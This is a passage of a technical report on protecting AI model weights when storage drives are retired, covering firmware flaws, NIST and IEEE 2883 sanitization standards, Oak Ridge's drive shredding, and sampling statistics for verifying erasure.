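Many drives store the encryption key in flash memory, where the translation layer can leave an old copy behind, just as it does with a file. This happened in several SanDisk models made by Western Digital. Western Digital's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SanDisk X600 SATA SED SSD* describes a flaw in the firmware that spreads wear across the chips, which could leave encryption keys on the drive after they were supposed to be erased. Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel, two researchers in the Netherlands, reported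 the problem. The vulnerability record *CVE-2019-11686* (2020) also lists the X300, X300s and X400 as affected.

Western Digital released a firmware patch and recommended software encryption, in which the computer encrypts data before sending it to the drive. Anyone who recovered a leftover drive key would then get only data still encrypted by the computer. An owner should install such a patch before erasing the drive, because it may correct future erasures without removing old copies of a key.

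Other flaws weaken the protection of data on a drive that still holds its encryption key. In November 2018, the US government's National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center warned in *Self-Encrypting Solid-State Drive Vulnerabilities* that attackers could exploit weaknesses in some drives' hardware encryption to obtain sensitive information. It referred users to advisories from Microsoft and Samsung and to vendors' patches. Intel (2020) disclosed that some of its drives, including data-centre models, did not adequately protect credentials from a person with physical access, and issued firmware updates for them.

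This kind of flaw is most dangerous when someone returns a failed drive under warranty without erasing it, because the recipient has physical access and as much time as they like.

The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2021-33082* also covers data-centre products. It describes firmware in some Intel solid-state and Optane drives that did not remove sensitive information before reuse. Operators therefore need to record each drive's serial number, exact model and firmware version so that they can tell which released drives a newly announced flaw affects.

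### What a read-back check can establish

A full read-back check shows what a drive returns at every address a computer can use. If the check finds no old data, a buyer who plugs in the drive and runs ordinary recovery software is unlikely to find any either. The check would have caught Drive B, whose file system still opened, the two drives that erased only their first address, and the unwiped drives that Morgan Stanley's contractor sold.

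But even a check that reads every address misses the spare flash. If a 3.84 TB drive had the same share of spare capacity as the 2011 drives, the check would miss 230 to 960 GB. At 8 bits per weight, 230 GB can hold 230 billion model weights.

Results from the addresses that the examiner does read can also be misleading. After an erase, firmware may return zeros without reading the flash, because its map has no entry for the address. On other drives, the check may be impossible because every read fails, and a failed read doesn't show that the old data is gone. SNIA's *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (2024) explains that block erase and cryptographic erase can cause this by invalidating the error-correction data stored with each page.

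A recent addition to the NVMe standard deals with part of this problem. After a successful sanitize operation, a drive that supports it can enter a verification state and return data despite the errors. The drive may return different data each time the examiner reads the same place, because manufacturers don't want to reveal how reliable their flash is, but the examiner can still look for recognizable old files. The drive's own firmware still supplies the data, so a firmware fault could affect both the erasure and the check.

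Examining a drive's memory chips directly tests whether the data was erased without relying on the drive's firmware. An operator could take a few spare drives of the same model and firmware version as those being retired, fill them several times with markers, and run its normal erase procedure. A laboratory would then remove the chips and search them for the markers, including in the spare areas and retired blocks.

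| Failure | Read-back check | Chip-level examination |
|---|---|---|
| The drive ignored the erase command | Usually finds it | Finds it |
| Old data remains in spare or retired blocks | Misses it | Finds it if the data is unencrypted |
| Firmware returns zeros but never erased the flash | Misses it | Finds it |
| A copy of the encryption key survives | Misses it | Likely to miss it unless the examiner knows where and how the drive stores keys |

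The examination destroys the drives, so an operator can use it to test an erasure procedure but not to check drives it wants to sell. The result applies only to the model, firmware version and procedure tested, and a drive with an unusual fault could behave differently. Choosing how many drives to examine is a sampling problem.

Encryption also limits what the laboratory can learn from the chips. If the operator used only cryptographic erase, the chips will be full of data that looks random, and the examiner can't tell whether the key is gone. If the operator also ran a block erase, the chips should be blank, and the erase missed any block that is still full of data.

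## What current standards require, and how Oak Ridge destroyed its drives

An operator with a reliable erase command still has to decide which drives to erase, which to destroy and what evidence to accept before releasing them. Many US organizations base these decisions on guidelines from NIST. The guidelines refer to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, for the technique to use on each kind of drive. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets stricter rules for classified media.

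### NIST's 2025 guidelines

Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2) on September 26, 2025, replacing a revision from December 2014. NIST has withdrawn the July 2025 draft, which differs from the final version in places. Private companies can choose whether to follow the guidelines' recommendations, but a separate standard requires federal agencies to have a sanitization program.

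The 2014 revision had an appendix with instructions for erasing various types of device. Chandramouli and Hibbard removed nearly all of these instructions and now ask each organization to run a program that covers all its media. In the July draft, the program starts with a written policy that sets a minimum sanitization method for each level of sensitivity. The policy also assigns responsibilities, covers training and equipment maintenance, and lists the assurances a drive's manufacturer should give. The new emphasis fits the failures at Savannah River and Morgan Stanley, where staff or contractors could have erased the drives but nobody made sure they did.

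The choice of method depends on how sensitive the data is and where the drive is going. Federal agencies rate data as low, moderate or high according to the harm its disclosure would do. Connolly explains in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that the final version of the NIST guidelines recommends purging over clearing whenever possible. Purging is enough for a drive the organization will reuse internally, whatever the data's rating. It may also be enough for a drive that leaves the organization after holding low- or moderate-rated data, but NIST advises destroying the drive if the data was rated high. Connolly writes for Blancco, which gains when customers erase drives instead of shredding them.

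One passage in the Chandramouli and Hibbard draft could mislead an AI company. It exempts unclassified media from sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and hold no personal or official-use-only information. Read literally, this would exempt media holding a private company's model weights. Elsewhere, the draft allows disposal without sanitization only if disclosure would harm neither the organization nor any individual. It is safer to apply this second test, which frontier weights clearly fail.

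The NIST draft also advises against overwriting hard drives many times, which some organizations used to do, in extreme cases with 39 passes. The extra passes add very little protection, so the draft tells anyone who needs more to purge or destroy the drive. The July draft still called degaussing a potential destruction technique, but according to Connolly, the final version two months later stated that it "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". Some newer hard drives need a stronger magnetic field than existing degaussers produce.

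#### Trusting the manufacturer

Purging usually depends on the drive's own firmware, so the owner has to trust the company that wrote it. The draft says users may find it "difficult or impossible" to know how a drive carries out a sanitize command. It suggests asking the manufacturer which areas the command skips, how long it takes and how the company has tested it. For cryptographic erase, it lists ten points that a manufacturer should address in writing, including how the drive generates keys and whether anyone can export them.

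NIST's sample answer for an imaginary hard drive shows why an owner should read such a statement closely. The drive keeps its device logs after a cryptographic erase, and it leaves one small area unencrypted for the software that checks a password at start-up. If the drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. A copy of the key could therefore survive in the damaged spot despite the reported success.

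Encrypted data also has to stay unreadable for as long as it is sensitive. Connolly notes that the final version cautions against relying on cryptographic erase for long-lived secrets, because future computers, including quantum computers, may break the encryption.

### Verification without routine sampling

NIST treats verification and validation as separate steps. Staff verify a clear or purge by checking that the tool finished, looking for errors and reviewing the drive's health. Someone then validates it by deciding whether the result is good enough for the data the drive held. If it isn't, staff try another technique or move to a stronger method.

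An operation can pass the first step and fail the second. The draft gives the example of a shredder that works normally but leaves optical disc pieces 50% larger than the organization accepts. Another example is staff using only ordinary writes to erase a drive that has spare capacity.

The 2014 revision provided for reading back all or a representative part of a drive after erasure. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say this is unnecessary after a clear or purge unless the organization requires it. Jetico, another seller of erasure software, says in *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026) that the final version keeps this change.

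Read-back can't reach spare flash, but without it staff rely heavily on the drive's own report. On that basis, they could have accepted Drive B from the 2011 experiment, which reported success but kept all its data.

At 3 GB per second, a 7.68 TB NVMe drive also takes only about 43 minutes to read in full, and a server can read several at once. An AI company that wants to release drives should therefore include a read-back check in its policy, as NIST allows. It should also test its erasure procedure periodically, as the federal security controls quoted in the draft already require agencies to do. Those tests would be a good time to examine the chips of a few spare drives.

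### What the records should contain

NIST recommends a certificate for each sanitized item. The draft certificate lists the manufacturer, model, serial number, sanitization method and technique, and the tool and its version. It also lists the drive's destination, if known, and the name, position and signature of the person who checked the result. It has a space for the verification method, with "full" and "quick sampling" as examples, so an organization that still reads its drives back can record how much it read. Connolly reports that the final version adds validation to the certificate.

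Staff can scan the barcodes for the model and serial number, and software can fill in the rest of the certificate. For large batches of media with very low sensitivity, the draft lets an organization skip the certificates.

Certificates cover only the drives that reach the person sanitizing them, so the draft recommends recording each drive when it enters the organization, leaves its last place of use and arrives for sanitization.

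After accepting the result, staff should remove any label showing the drive's old sensitivity. The floppy disk that an Allied employee found contained no classified files, but it led to an investigation simply because it was labeled secret.

### IEEE 2883 and NVMe drives

IEEE 2883, published in 2022, sets out how to clear, purge or destroy each type of storage. Hatfield, who edited it, gives several reasons for having a separate standard. The older guidance predated NVMe's Sanitize command and the widespread use of newer hard-drive recording methods. IEEE can revise a standard within a year, whereas the international standard that previously covered storage sanitization is revised about every ten years. IEEE 2883 also sets requirements that products and procedures can be checked against.

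The standard requires owners to sanitize every place that could hold user data, as well as places that hold information about the data that could guide a forensic examiner. A drive that keeps detailed logs after a cryptographic erase, like the one in NIST's sample statement, might therefore not meet the standard if the logs reveal the files' names or locations.

Hatfield also warns against terms such as "data wiping" and "secure deletion", which have no clear definition. Morgan Stanley's contract with its mover called for wiping. A better contract would name the method, the technique and the standard, so that both sides could tell whether the contractor had done the work as agreed.

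For NVMe drives, Hatfield and Jetico give matching accounts of clearing and purging. IEEE uses the word "destruct" where NIST uses "destroy".

| Method | Technique for an NVMe drive | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite every address, or use the Format command | Old physical copies may remain |
| Purge | Use the Sanitize command with block erase or cryptographic erase | Depends on the firmware |
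| Destruct | Melt or incinerate the drive | Nobody can reuse the drive |

The Sanitize command can also overwrite a drive, but Hatfield considers that unsuitable for flash because it wears out the cells.

IEEE 2883 supports cryptographic erase only when the encryption key exists solely on the drive. The final NIST guidelines, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, are less strict and explain when an organization may be able to use keys managed elsewhere. A facility that keeps its drives' keys on a central server could therefore follow NIST and still not comply with IEEE 2883. It can avoid this problem by also running a block erase.

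#### Checking the result

Under Hatfield's process, an owner asks whether it has the tools to carry out and verify a method before choosing it. A company that can run a Sanitize command but can't check the result should choose another method or get the tools to verify it.

On an NVMe drive, a technician would first check which sanitize operations the drive supports, then start one and read the drive's status log until it shows success or failure. If the drive supports the newer verification state, the technician can next use that state to read the flash. After a block erase, some manufacturers' drives return all zeros and others all ones, so an inspector who expects only zeros could reject a properly erased drive.

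If a check fails, the owner may have to destroy the drive. SNIA advises destruction only when other sanitization methods fail or the owner can't verify them, for example because a drive no longer responds to commands. NIST and Hatfield are more cautious about sensitive drives that leave the organization, and Hatfield recommends destruction when disclosure would have severe effects. The more cautious advice is easier to defend for frontier weights, because a replaceable drive is a smaller loss than a copied model, which the owner cannot recall.

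#### Why shredding no longer qualifies

IEEE 2883 classifies shredding and pulverizing as obsolete. Modern media store data so densely that a small fragment may still contain a lot of it. SNIA gives the example of a 2 mm by 2 mm piece of a hard drive's disk.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a 7.7 TB hard drive has seven disks, each with about 6,400 square millimetres of recording area per side. Each disk holds 1.1 TB, or about 172 MB per square millimetre counting both sides. The 2 mm fragment then has room for about 690 MB, enough for more than 21 million 32-byte keys. Reading it would require a laboratory, and the files would be in pieces, but purging and destroying are supposed to prevent recovery even in a laboratory.

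NIST reached a similar conclusion, but less clearly. Its draft lists shredding and pulverizing as ways to destroy media, but a few lines later NIST tells organizations to avoid both for all but the least sensitive data. Connolly says the final version keeps the restriction. A disposal company that advertises "NIST-compliant shredding" may therefore be offering a method that NIST advises against for the customer's data.

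It is less clear whether grinding a flash drive into very fine particles is acceptable. Jetico's table of IEEE 2883 techniques allows disintegration to about 2 mm, but Hatfield and SNIA name only melting and incineration as approved for a solid-state drive. A flash fragment would be harder to read than a piece of a hard disk, because breaking the chip severs the circuits that normally read its cells. An owner can avoid the dispute by having the particles incinerated.

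### Stricter rules for classified media

NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve them. For classified media, the main reference is the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual*, dated December 2020. To release a solid-state drive under the manual, the owner must disintegrate it into particles of about 2 mm or burn it to ash. A success message from a sanitize command isn't enough, and neither is destroying an encryption key. The NSA also publishes lists of destruction equipment it has evaluated.

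Under the NSA's approach, an inspector can measure the remains without having to trust the drive's firmware.

The NSA's rules don't apply to a private company's weights unless the weights are classified. A company can still adopt the rules, since NIST names them as an alternative to IEEE 2883.

### One drive with three possible destinations

Suppose an AI company removes a working 7.68 TB NVMe drive from a server that trained a frontier model. The company first has to rate how sensitive the drive's data is. Under NIST's draft, owners should assume that media contain information as sensitive as the system they came from, so the company can't lower the rating just because nobody remembers saving weights on this drive. It rates the drive high because a leak of the weights would do severe harm.

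| Destination | Does the company keep control? | NIST method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another server in the same facility | Yes | Purge | The company reuses the drive |
| Sale to an outside buyer | No | Destroy | The company cannot sell the drive |
| Exchange under warranty | No | Destroy | The company keeps and destroys the drive, and may lose the replacement |

**Reuse inside the facility.** The company checks whether encryption was on before the first weights were written to the drive. If it doesn't know, under the draft it should not rely on cryptographic erase. It can run a block erase in any case, and add a cryptographic erase if the drive supports both. Staff then check the status log, read the drive back, decide whether to accept the result, and complete the certificate. If the erase fails twice, they destroy the drive.

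"Inside the facility" here means another machine in the closed research cluster, because moving hardware to a service that customers use is in effect a release. The draft says owners should consider who may see the data as well as who controls the hardware, since engineers and salespeople, for example, may work at the same company.

NIST recommends destroying a drive that held high-rated data before it leaves the organization, even if the purge appears to have worked. If the company had rated the weights moderate, it might have been able to purge the drive and sell it. Because the rating affects whether the drive can be sold, the person who sets it should not be someone whose budget benefits from the sale.

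A rating can also fall over time. The draft asks owners to consider how long data will stay sensitive. If the company later publishes the model, its weights no longer need protection, but the same drive may hold users' prompts or a key that still works.

**Warranty return.** NIST's draft counts a drive as outside the organization's control if a supplier exchanges it and won't send it back. The company then has the same choice as with a sale, but in practice it often has to destroy the drive because it can't erase one that has stopped responding.

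Under the draft's exception for maintenance, a drive sent out for repair still counts as under the organization's control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of its data. This may satisfy the guidelines, but the supplier's technicians still have access to the weights, and the company has only a promise that they will not copy them. It is safer to agree before purchase on a support contract that lets the company keep failed drives and still receive replacements.

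### How Oak Ridge retired Alpine

In 2024, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy site in Tennessee, had to dispose of more than 32,000 hard drives from Alpine, the storage system of the Summit supercomputer. The laboratory had decided to run Summit for an extra year and first needed to replace Alpine, which was old and failing. It moved users' data to other storage before taking Alpine apart.

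Alpine's 40 cabinets held 32,494 hard drives with 250 petabytes of usable space, or about 7.7 TB per drive. Staff removed every drive by hand, roughly 20 tons in all. They took the drives in locked bins to a secure location on the site, where a local company, ShredPro Secure, had brought a mobile shredder.

A technician fed the drives into the top of a waist-high machine, where rotating metal teeth tore them into irregular strips a few inches in size. A conveyor carried the strips to a bin for the laboratory's metal recycling program, whose income goes back into the laboratory's budget.

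Oak Ridge had done a similar job in 2019, when it retired an earlier system called Atlas. Staff did all the work themselves that time.

| | Atlas, 2019 | Alpine and other systems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | About 20,000 | About 42,500 |
| Who destroyed them | Laboratory staff | Contractor, on site |
| Time | 9 months | Under 2 months |
| Drives per month | About 2,200 | More than 21,000 |
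| Cost | Substantially higher | Significantly lower |

The 2024 total includes about 10,000 drives from other systems. The saving is Oak Ridge's own claim, and it did not publish the cost of either job. The laboratory processed drives more than nine times as fast, which is a large enough difference to be convincing.

The shredder could destroy a drive every ten seconds and in theory up to 3,500 a day, so it could have processed all 42,500 in about 12 days. Workers presumably spent the rest of the two months removing drives from cabinets, moving bins and clearing away the metal. A facility planning a similar job should budget mainly for that labour. The Alpine project also gave Oak Ridge a business case for buying its own shredder, which it expects to be cheaper in the long run.

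Bringing the shredder to the drives was also a sound choice for security, because Alpine's drives, unlike Morgan Stanley's, stayed on the owner's site until they were shredded.

Oak Ridge's shredding would not meet IEEE 2883, which had already classed the method as obsolete, and it would not be suitable for drives that held frontier weights. Paul Abston, who leads infrastructure operations at the laboratory's computing centre, said the strips were "impossible to reconstruct into a functioning drive". NIST's test is harder to pass, because a laboratory might read data from a fragment without rebuilding the drive. If Alpine's drives had seven disks like the one in the earlier example, a 50 mm by 20 mm strip could hold about 170 GB, or 170 billion weights at 8 bits each.

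The data on Oak Ridge's drives was not especially sensitive. Abston said it was unclassified but still belonged to the laboratory's users. The strips went for metal recycling, and an attacker would have needed to find the right ones among tons of scrap and then read them in a laboratory. That is probably enough protection for ordinary scientific data.

### Verifying that drives were destroyed

Oak Ridge knew that Alpine contained 32,494 drives, and the locked bins made theft harder, but neither fact proves that every drive reached the shredder. Oak Ridge's published account does not describe staff recording serial numbers there, or anyone witnessing the destruction on behalf of the data's owners.

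The cheapest improvement would be for staff to count the drives at each stage and compare the number in the inventory with the number they removed and the number that went into the machine. But a count can't detect a substitution, because the total stays the same if someone takes a drive from a bin and replaces it with a broken one from elsewhere.

To catch this, staff have to scan each drive's serial number as it leaves its slot and again just before it enters the shredder, then investigate every number that appears on only one list. Assuming five seconds per scan, the second scan of 42,500 drives would take about 59 hours. The shredder needs ten seconds per drive, so a second person could do the scanning without slowing it down.

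Even matching lists leave a small gap, because someone could scan a drive, pocket it and shred something else. A witness who does not work for the disposal company should therefore see both the scan and the drive going into the machine. Someone also has to account for the drives between removal and shredding, as the theft in Kanagawa showed. If the bins stand overnight, staff can record the number on each bin's seal in the evening and check it in the morning.

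For destroyed media, NIST's draft defines verification as inspecting what is left. If the policy sets a maximum particle size of 2 mm, the inspector can pass some of the material through a sieve and send anything too large back through the machine. Checking a sample only at the start of the day isn't enough, because blades wear and screens can break. After incineration, the inspector looks for recognizable pieces of chips or disks.

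None of these checks can replace another. Shredded strips may still hold gigabytes of data even if the serial list is perfect, and a bin of fine dust may come from the wrong drives. Mistakes are also permanent, as Morgan Stanley found when its serial numbers didn't match. An owner who finds a discrepancy before shredding can still open the bin and check the drives.

### What destruction costs

Hatfield estimates that owners destroy tens of millions of drives each year, often because customers insist on it even when verifiable erasure is possible. Shredding makes it hard to recover the rare-earth magnets inside hard drives. Melting and incineration, which IEEE 2883 accepts, use a lot of energy, can release hazardous substances and leave no chance of recovering valuable materials. An owner that replaces shredding with a furnace gains security but loses the kind of scrap income that Oak Ridge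 received.

Oak Ridge probably gave up only a modest resale value by destroying Alpine's drives. The system had been in service since 2018 and was failing, so many buyers would not have wanted them. At an illustrative price of $20 per drive, the laboratory would have given up about $650,000, before subtracting the cost of erasing, testing and selling the drives. Newer drives are worth more, and Google's reuse of wiped drives suggests that large operators find erasing and reusing drives worthwhile.

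Erasing the drives before removing them could have improved security without adding much time. Overwriting 7.7 TB at 200 MB per second takes about 11 hours, and a storage system can in principle overwrite many drives at once. A drive stolen from a bin would already have been erased, and the size of the strips would have mattered much less. NIST's draft also recommends erasing first when using cryptographic erase, which an organization can run before sending a drive to a sanitization facility.

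An AI operator could combine the two methods for drives it has to destroy by purging every working drive while it is still in the server, recording the result against the serial number, and then destroying the drive on site. Drives that can't complete the purge would need the most careful handling, since they may still hold all their data. The operator should keep them in a separate locked container and have them incinerated in front of a witness who checks each serial number.

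## What sampling can show about drives, compared with contamination

A company that erases drives for reuse has to decide how many to read back afterwards. A contractor may offer to test a random 10% of each batch. This is a good way to find a fault that affects many drives, but it will usually miss a single drive that a technician forgot to erase. One missed drive matters because a 7.68 TB drive can hold several complete copies of a model.

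### Sampling a lot of drives

Suppose a company says it has erased 2,000 drives, and an inspector picks some at random and reads each one in full. Assume for now that a full read always exposes a drive that still holds data. Let N be the number of drives in the lot, M the number the company failed to erase, and n the number the inspector checks.

The first drive the inspector picks is clean with probability (N − M)/N. If it is clean, N − 1 drives remain and N − M − 1 of them are clean, so the next pick is clean with probability (N − M − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying one such fraction for each pick gives the chance that the inspector sees only clean drives:

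chance of overlooking all M = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

When M is 1, the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next, which leaves 1 − n/N. A check of 200 drives overlooks a single missed drive 90% of the time, because the missed drive is equally likely to be anywhere in the lot and 90% of the lot goes unread. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the inspector must check 1,900 drives.

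When a check covers n of N drives, each missed drive has about a 1 − n/N chance of being left out, so the chance of overlooking all M missed drives is close to (1 − n/N)ᴹ. For ten missed drives and a 10% check, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table uses the exact formula.

| Missed drives among 2,000 | Chance that a check of 200 overlooks them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
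|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,900 |
| 2 | 81% | 1,553 |
| 5 | 59% | 901 |
| 10 | 35% | 517 |
| 20 | 12% | 277 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 115 |

An inspector can also use a clean sample to set an upper limit on the number of missed drives. If 1% of a very large lot were faulty, 299 random picks would all be clean just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). In a lot of 2,000, a random sample of 299 would include none of 18 missed drives 5.3% of the time, and none of 19 missed drives 4.5% of the time. After 299 clean results, the company can rule out 19 or more missed drives at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 18, which could hold 138 TB in total at 7.68 TB each.

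"95% confidence" here means that if the lot had 19 or more missed drives, a sample of this size would find at least one at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that 18 missed drives are likely, or that the lot is clean. EPA similarly notes that in radiation surveys, failing to reject the starting assumption does not show that it is true.

Some sample sizes are less reassuring than they sound because they come from a formula for estimating percentages, as in an opinion poll. Medsger, Srinivasan and Wu use this formula in *Information Theoretic and Statistical Drive Sanitization Models*, for software that samples a drive and wipes only the areas where it finds data. Applied to a lot of 2,000 drives, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 323. That is enough to estimate what share of the lot is faulty, but if only one drive was left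 unwiped, the sample would miss it 84% of the time.

These figures assume that the lot includes every drive the company removed. If someone took a drive before the inspector drew the sample, the sample could not include it. The company should therefore reconcile the serial numbers first, and the inspector, not the contractor, should make the random draw. If a selected drive returns only errors, as some do after a block erase, it should count as unchecked. An inspector who replaces every such drive with a readable one may leave a whole group of drives out of the sample.

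### Sampling inside one drive

The same formula applies inside a drive if N is the number of chunks on it and M is the number that still hold old data. A 7.68 TB drive has 7.68 million chunks of 1 MB. If 44 MB of old data fills 44 of them, an inspector who reads a random 10% of the chunks has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁴) of finding some of it, whatever the size of the drive. Sampling can only find data at addresses that a computer can read through the drive's interface, which exclude the spare flash.

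Large weight files are much easier to find. One-eighth of a 1 TB file fills 125,000 chunks of 1 MB each, and reading 281 random chunks gives a 99% chance of finding some of it. At 3 GB per second, that takes about a tenth of a second. But a 32-byte key normally sits in one chunk, so reading 10% of the drive gives only a 10% chance of finding it.

Investigators use the same arithmetic to search seized drives quickly. Young, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Distinct Sector Hashes for Target File Detection*, calculated the chance of finding 4 MB of known content on a 1 TB drive by reading random 512-byte sectors. Reading one million sectors, or 0.05% of the drive, gave a 98.17% chance, and reading half as many gave 86.47%. Because the sectors are chosen at random, the chance is the same whether the content is grouped together or scattered across the drive.

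Small reads provide more samples from the same amount of data, since 4 MB is 8,000 sectors but only four 1 MB chunks. On a hard drive, however, each read takes extra time because the head has to move. Young and colleagues estimated that reading a million sectors in sorted order would take 30 minutes, compared with about 200 minutes for the whole drive. Flash drives have no moving head, so small reads slow them down less.

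Commercial erasure software already samples this way. Blancco's drive eraser, for example, lets users verify anywhere from 1% to 100% of each drive. A 1% check in 1 MB chunks would detect 44 MB of old data only 36% of the time, though smaller reads of the same total would do better. A certificate that lists a drive as verified should therefore state the percentage checked and the size of each read.

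An inspector with limited time should usually read part of every drive. Reading 10% of each of 2,000 drives covers about 1.5 petabytes, the same amount as reading 200 drives in full. If one drive still holds a large share of a model, reading 10% of every drive is almost certain to find it, while reading 200 drives in full has only a 10% chance. Either plan has a 10% chance of finding a single key. At 3 GB per second, a 10% read takes a little over four minutes per drive, so a bench that reads 24 drives at once could finish all 2,000 in about six hours.

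### What a read-back check looks for

The simplest check compares each chunk with the pattern that the erasure should have left, such as all zeros. The inspector has to know what that drive model writes, because some drives write random data or a nonzero pattern when their firmware erases them, according to Blancco's *Data is found on the drive after a successful erasure*. One 1 TB Seagate hard drive, for example, writes a repeating four-byte pattern. Data that doesn't match the expected pattern needs an explanation, because an inspector who accepts it without one could pass a drive full of weights.

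Another check looks for file signatures, the characteristic bytes that identify a type of file. These usually appear at the start, and Garfinkel, Nelson and colleagues (2010) found in *Using purpose-built functions and block hashes to enable small block and sub-file forensics* that most blocks of a file have no such features. Weights files are particularly hard to detect this way because they are mostly long runs of numbers, so a signature search might recognize the first block of a terabyte-sized file and miss the rest.

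A company that knows which files it is looking for can search more effectively with *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from data. A hash of a whole file won't match if part of the file is missing, so Young and colleagues hashed each small block separately. In a collection of about 975,000 government files, 99.46% of the 4 KB blocks occurred only once. A matching block on a drive is therefore strong evidence that the drive holds, or once held, the file it came from.

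Matching blocks by their hashes also works when a file is split across several drives. If a drive holds only every eighth section of a weights file, its blocks still match as long as they line up with the drive's sectors. A 2 TB weights file has about 488 million blocks of 4 KB. Young and colleagues set out to build a database of about twice that size, a billion hashes, that would run on a laptop. An outside inspector would need only the hashes, so the company would not have to hand over the weights. But the method finds only exact copies. Saving the weights at a different precision, compressing them or encrypting them changes every block, and the list of hashes does not cover prompts or keys.

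A randomness test works without a list of known files. Medsger and colleagues measure a block's *entropy*, which here means how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in it. A block that repeats one value scores 0 bits per byte, and a block in which all 256 occur equally often scores 8. A random 4 KB block scores about 7.95, because chance makes some values slightly more common. Text scores much lower. Weights stored at 16 bits usually score lower than random data too, because most are small numbers with similar leading bits.

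### Why leftover ciphertext looks like a random overwrite

Encryption defeats the randomness test. Suppose an inspector reads three drives and finds random-looking data on all of them.

| What happened to the drive | What the inspector sees | Can anyone recover the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overwrote the weights with random bytes | Random-looking data | Not from the addresses they overwrote |
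| Staff encrypted the weights and destroyed every copy of the key | Random-looking data | No, unless someone breaks the encryption |
| Staff encrypted the weights, and a copy of the key survives in a backup | Random-looking data | Yes |

Cryptographers design a good cipher so that nobody without the key can tell its output from random bytes in any practical amount of time. In a 4,096-byte block of either ciphertext or random data, each byte value appears about 16 times on average. Medsger and colleagues note that high entropy across a whole drive can mean the drive was either overwritten with random data or encrypted.

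Garfinkel and colleagues developed a test for an easier problem, telling compressed data from encrypted data. It identified 21% of the compressed 4 KB blocks and misclassified only 95 of about 1.28 million encrypted blocks as compressed. The test relies on slight repetition that remains in compressed data but is absent from encrypted data. They did not try to tell encrypted data from random data.

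A narrower check is still useful after a cryptographic erase. Blancco's *Verifiable Data Destruction* reports that IEEE 2883 recommends reading a location whose earlier contents are known and confirming that the read no longer returns them. This catches a drive that did not carry out the command and is still decrypting its data with the old key, but it cannot show that nobody kept a copy of the key.

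Finishing with a block erase avoids much of this ambiguity. If the company's policy requires a random overwrite, the company can generate the bytes from a recorded starting value. The inspector can then regenerate the same bytes and compare them with the drive's contents.

### How stored data differs from contamination

Radiation surveyors also infer the condition of a whole item from a limited number of measurements, but several of the things that make this reasonable for contamination are not true of stored data.

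| | Radioactive contamination | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The material emits radiation by itself | Someone has to power the drive and read it |
| Detection limit | Depends on background, distance and counting time | Depends on how much of the drive the check reads and can reach |
| Averaging | Often acceptable over an area or batch | Meaningless across drives |
| Hidden locations | Inside machines, under paint | Spare flash, retired blocks, overlooked chips |
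| Harm | Grows roughly with the amount | A tiny key may matter more than gigabytes of logs |
| Adversary | Usually none | May choose the drive, the location and the format |

**Detection.** Background radiation can conceal weak contamination even when the detector is in the right place. A drive that should hold only zeros has no comparable background, so a check will almost certainly detect even one wrong byte at the addresses it reads, but it can't detect anything at the addresses it skips. A surveyor can find weaker contamination by counting for longer, but an inspector who rereads the same addresses learns almost nothing new.

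The DOE order that MARSAME uses as an example allows a small area to have up to three times the average limit, though EPA warns against deliberately diluting high concentrations. For drives, an average can hide one that is full of data. If a lot contains one full 7.68 TB drive and 1,999 blank ones, the average is 3.84 GB per drive, or 0.05% of capacity, but the person who buys the full drive still gets everything on it.

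EPA lets surveyors measure only the accessible parts of some low-risk items if those parts have a known and accepted relationship to the hidden ones. A flash drive has no such relationship between its readable addresses and its spare flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard also warned in their July draft that a drive may seem fully functional when errors have made part of it unreachable.

**Harm.** A tiny remnant can contain a complete key, so an inspector can't set a safe limit in bytes the way a regulator sets one in becquerels. Removing a contaminated tool from someone's garage ends the exposure, but recovering a drive may not, because the buyer may have copied it before returning it.

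Unlike contamination, an insider can adapt to a sampling plan. Older versions of Blancco's software read each drive at identical intervals, so someone who knew the spacing could have hidden data in the gaps. Since version 6.2.0, the software has picked random sectors in each part of the drive, which makes this harder. Random selection of whole drives helps less, because an insider who needs to get only one drive past a 10% check has a 90% chance of success. If the company accepts random-looking data as proof of erasure, an insider can also encrypt the weights so that the drive passes even when the inspector reads all of it.

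### What carries over from radiation surveys

Using an item's history to decide how closely to check it works well for drives, as it does for contamination. The relevant history includes which server the drive came from, whether encryption was on before the drive stored any sensitive files, and whether the erase command reported errors. A drive from a training cluster deserves more scrutiny than one from a machine that never held weights, and a drive of unknown origin should get the most.

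Classification also applies to drives, but it gives little support for testing only 10% of erased ones. EPA exempts a cleaned item from Class 1, and so from full measurement, only if the item has no hard-to-measure areas and its contamination is easy to remove. EPA also asks for documented evidence that the cleaning method works on that kind of item. An erased flash drive is like a cleaned item, and its spare flash is a hard-to-measure area. By the same reasoning, the company should check every drive that held weights and sample only those that probably never did.

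For lower-risk items, EPA advises combining targeted and random measurements. An inspector could likewise check every drive that needed a second erase attempt, plus a random selection of the others. The targeted checks cover the drives most likely to still hold data, and the random ones test whether the company was right about which drives those are. But MARSAME's formula for how much of a Class 2 item to measure doesn't apply, because it depends on measurement noise and the distance from an action level, which have no clear equivalents on a drive that should be blank.

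Independent checking is at least as important for drives as for contaminated equipment. DestructData, which sells data-destruction equipment, quotes NIST's 2014 guidelines as calling for a second check with a tool from a different developer. It also says that the people who take representative samples should not have done the erasing. A different tool can expose a software fault that the original tool would repeat, and different staff have less reason to overlook mistakes in the erasing.

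### Process control or a check of every drive

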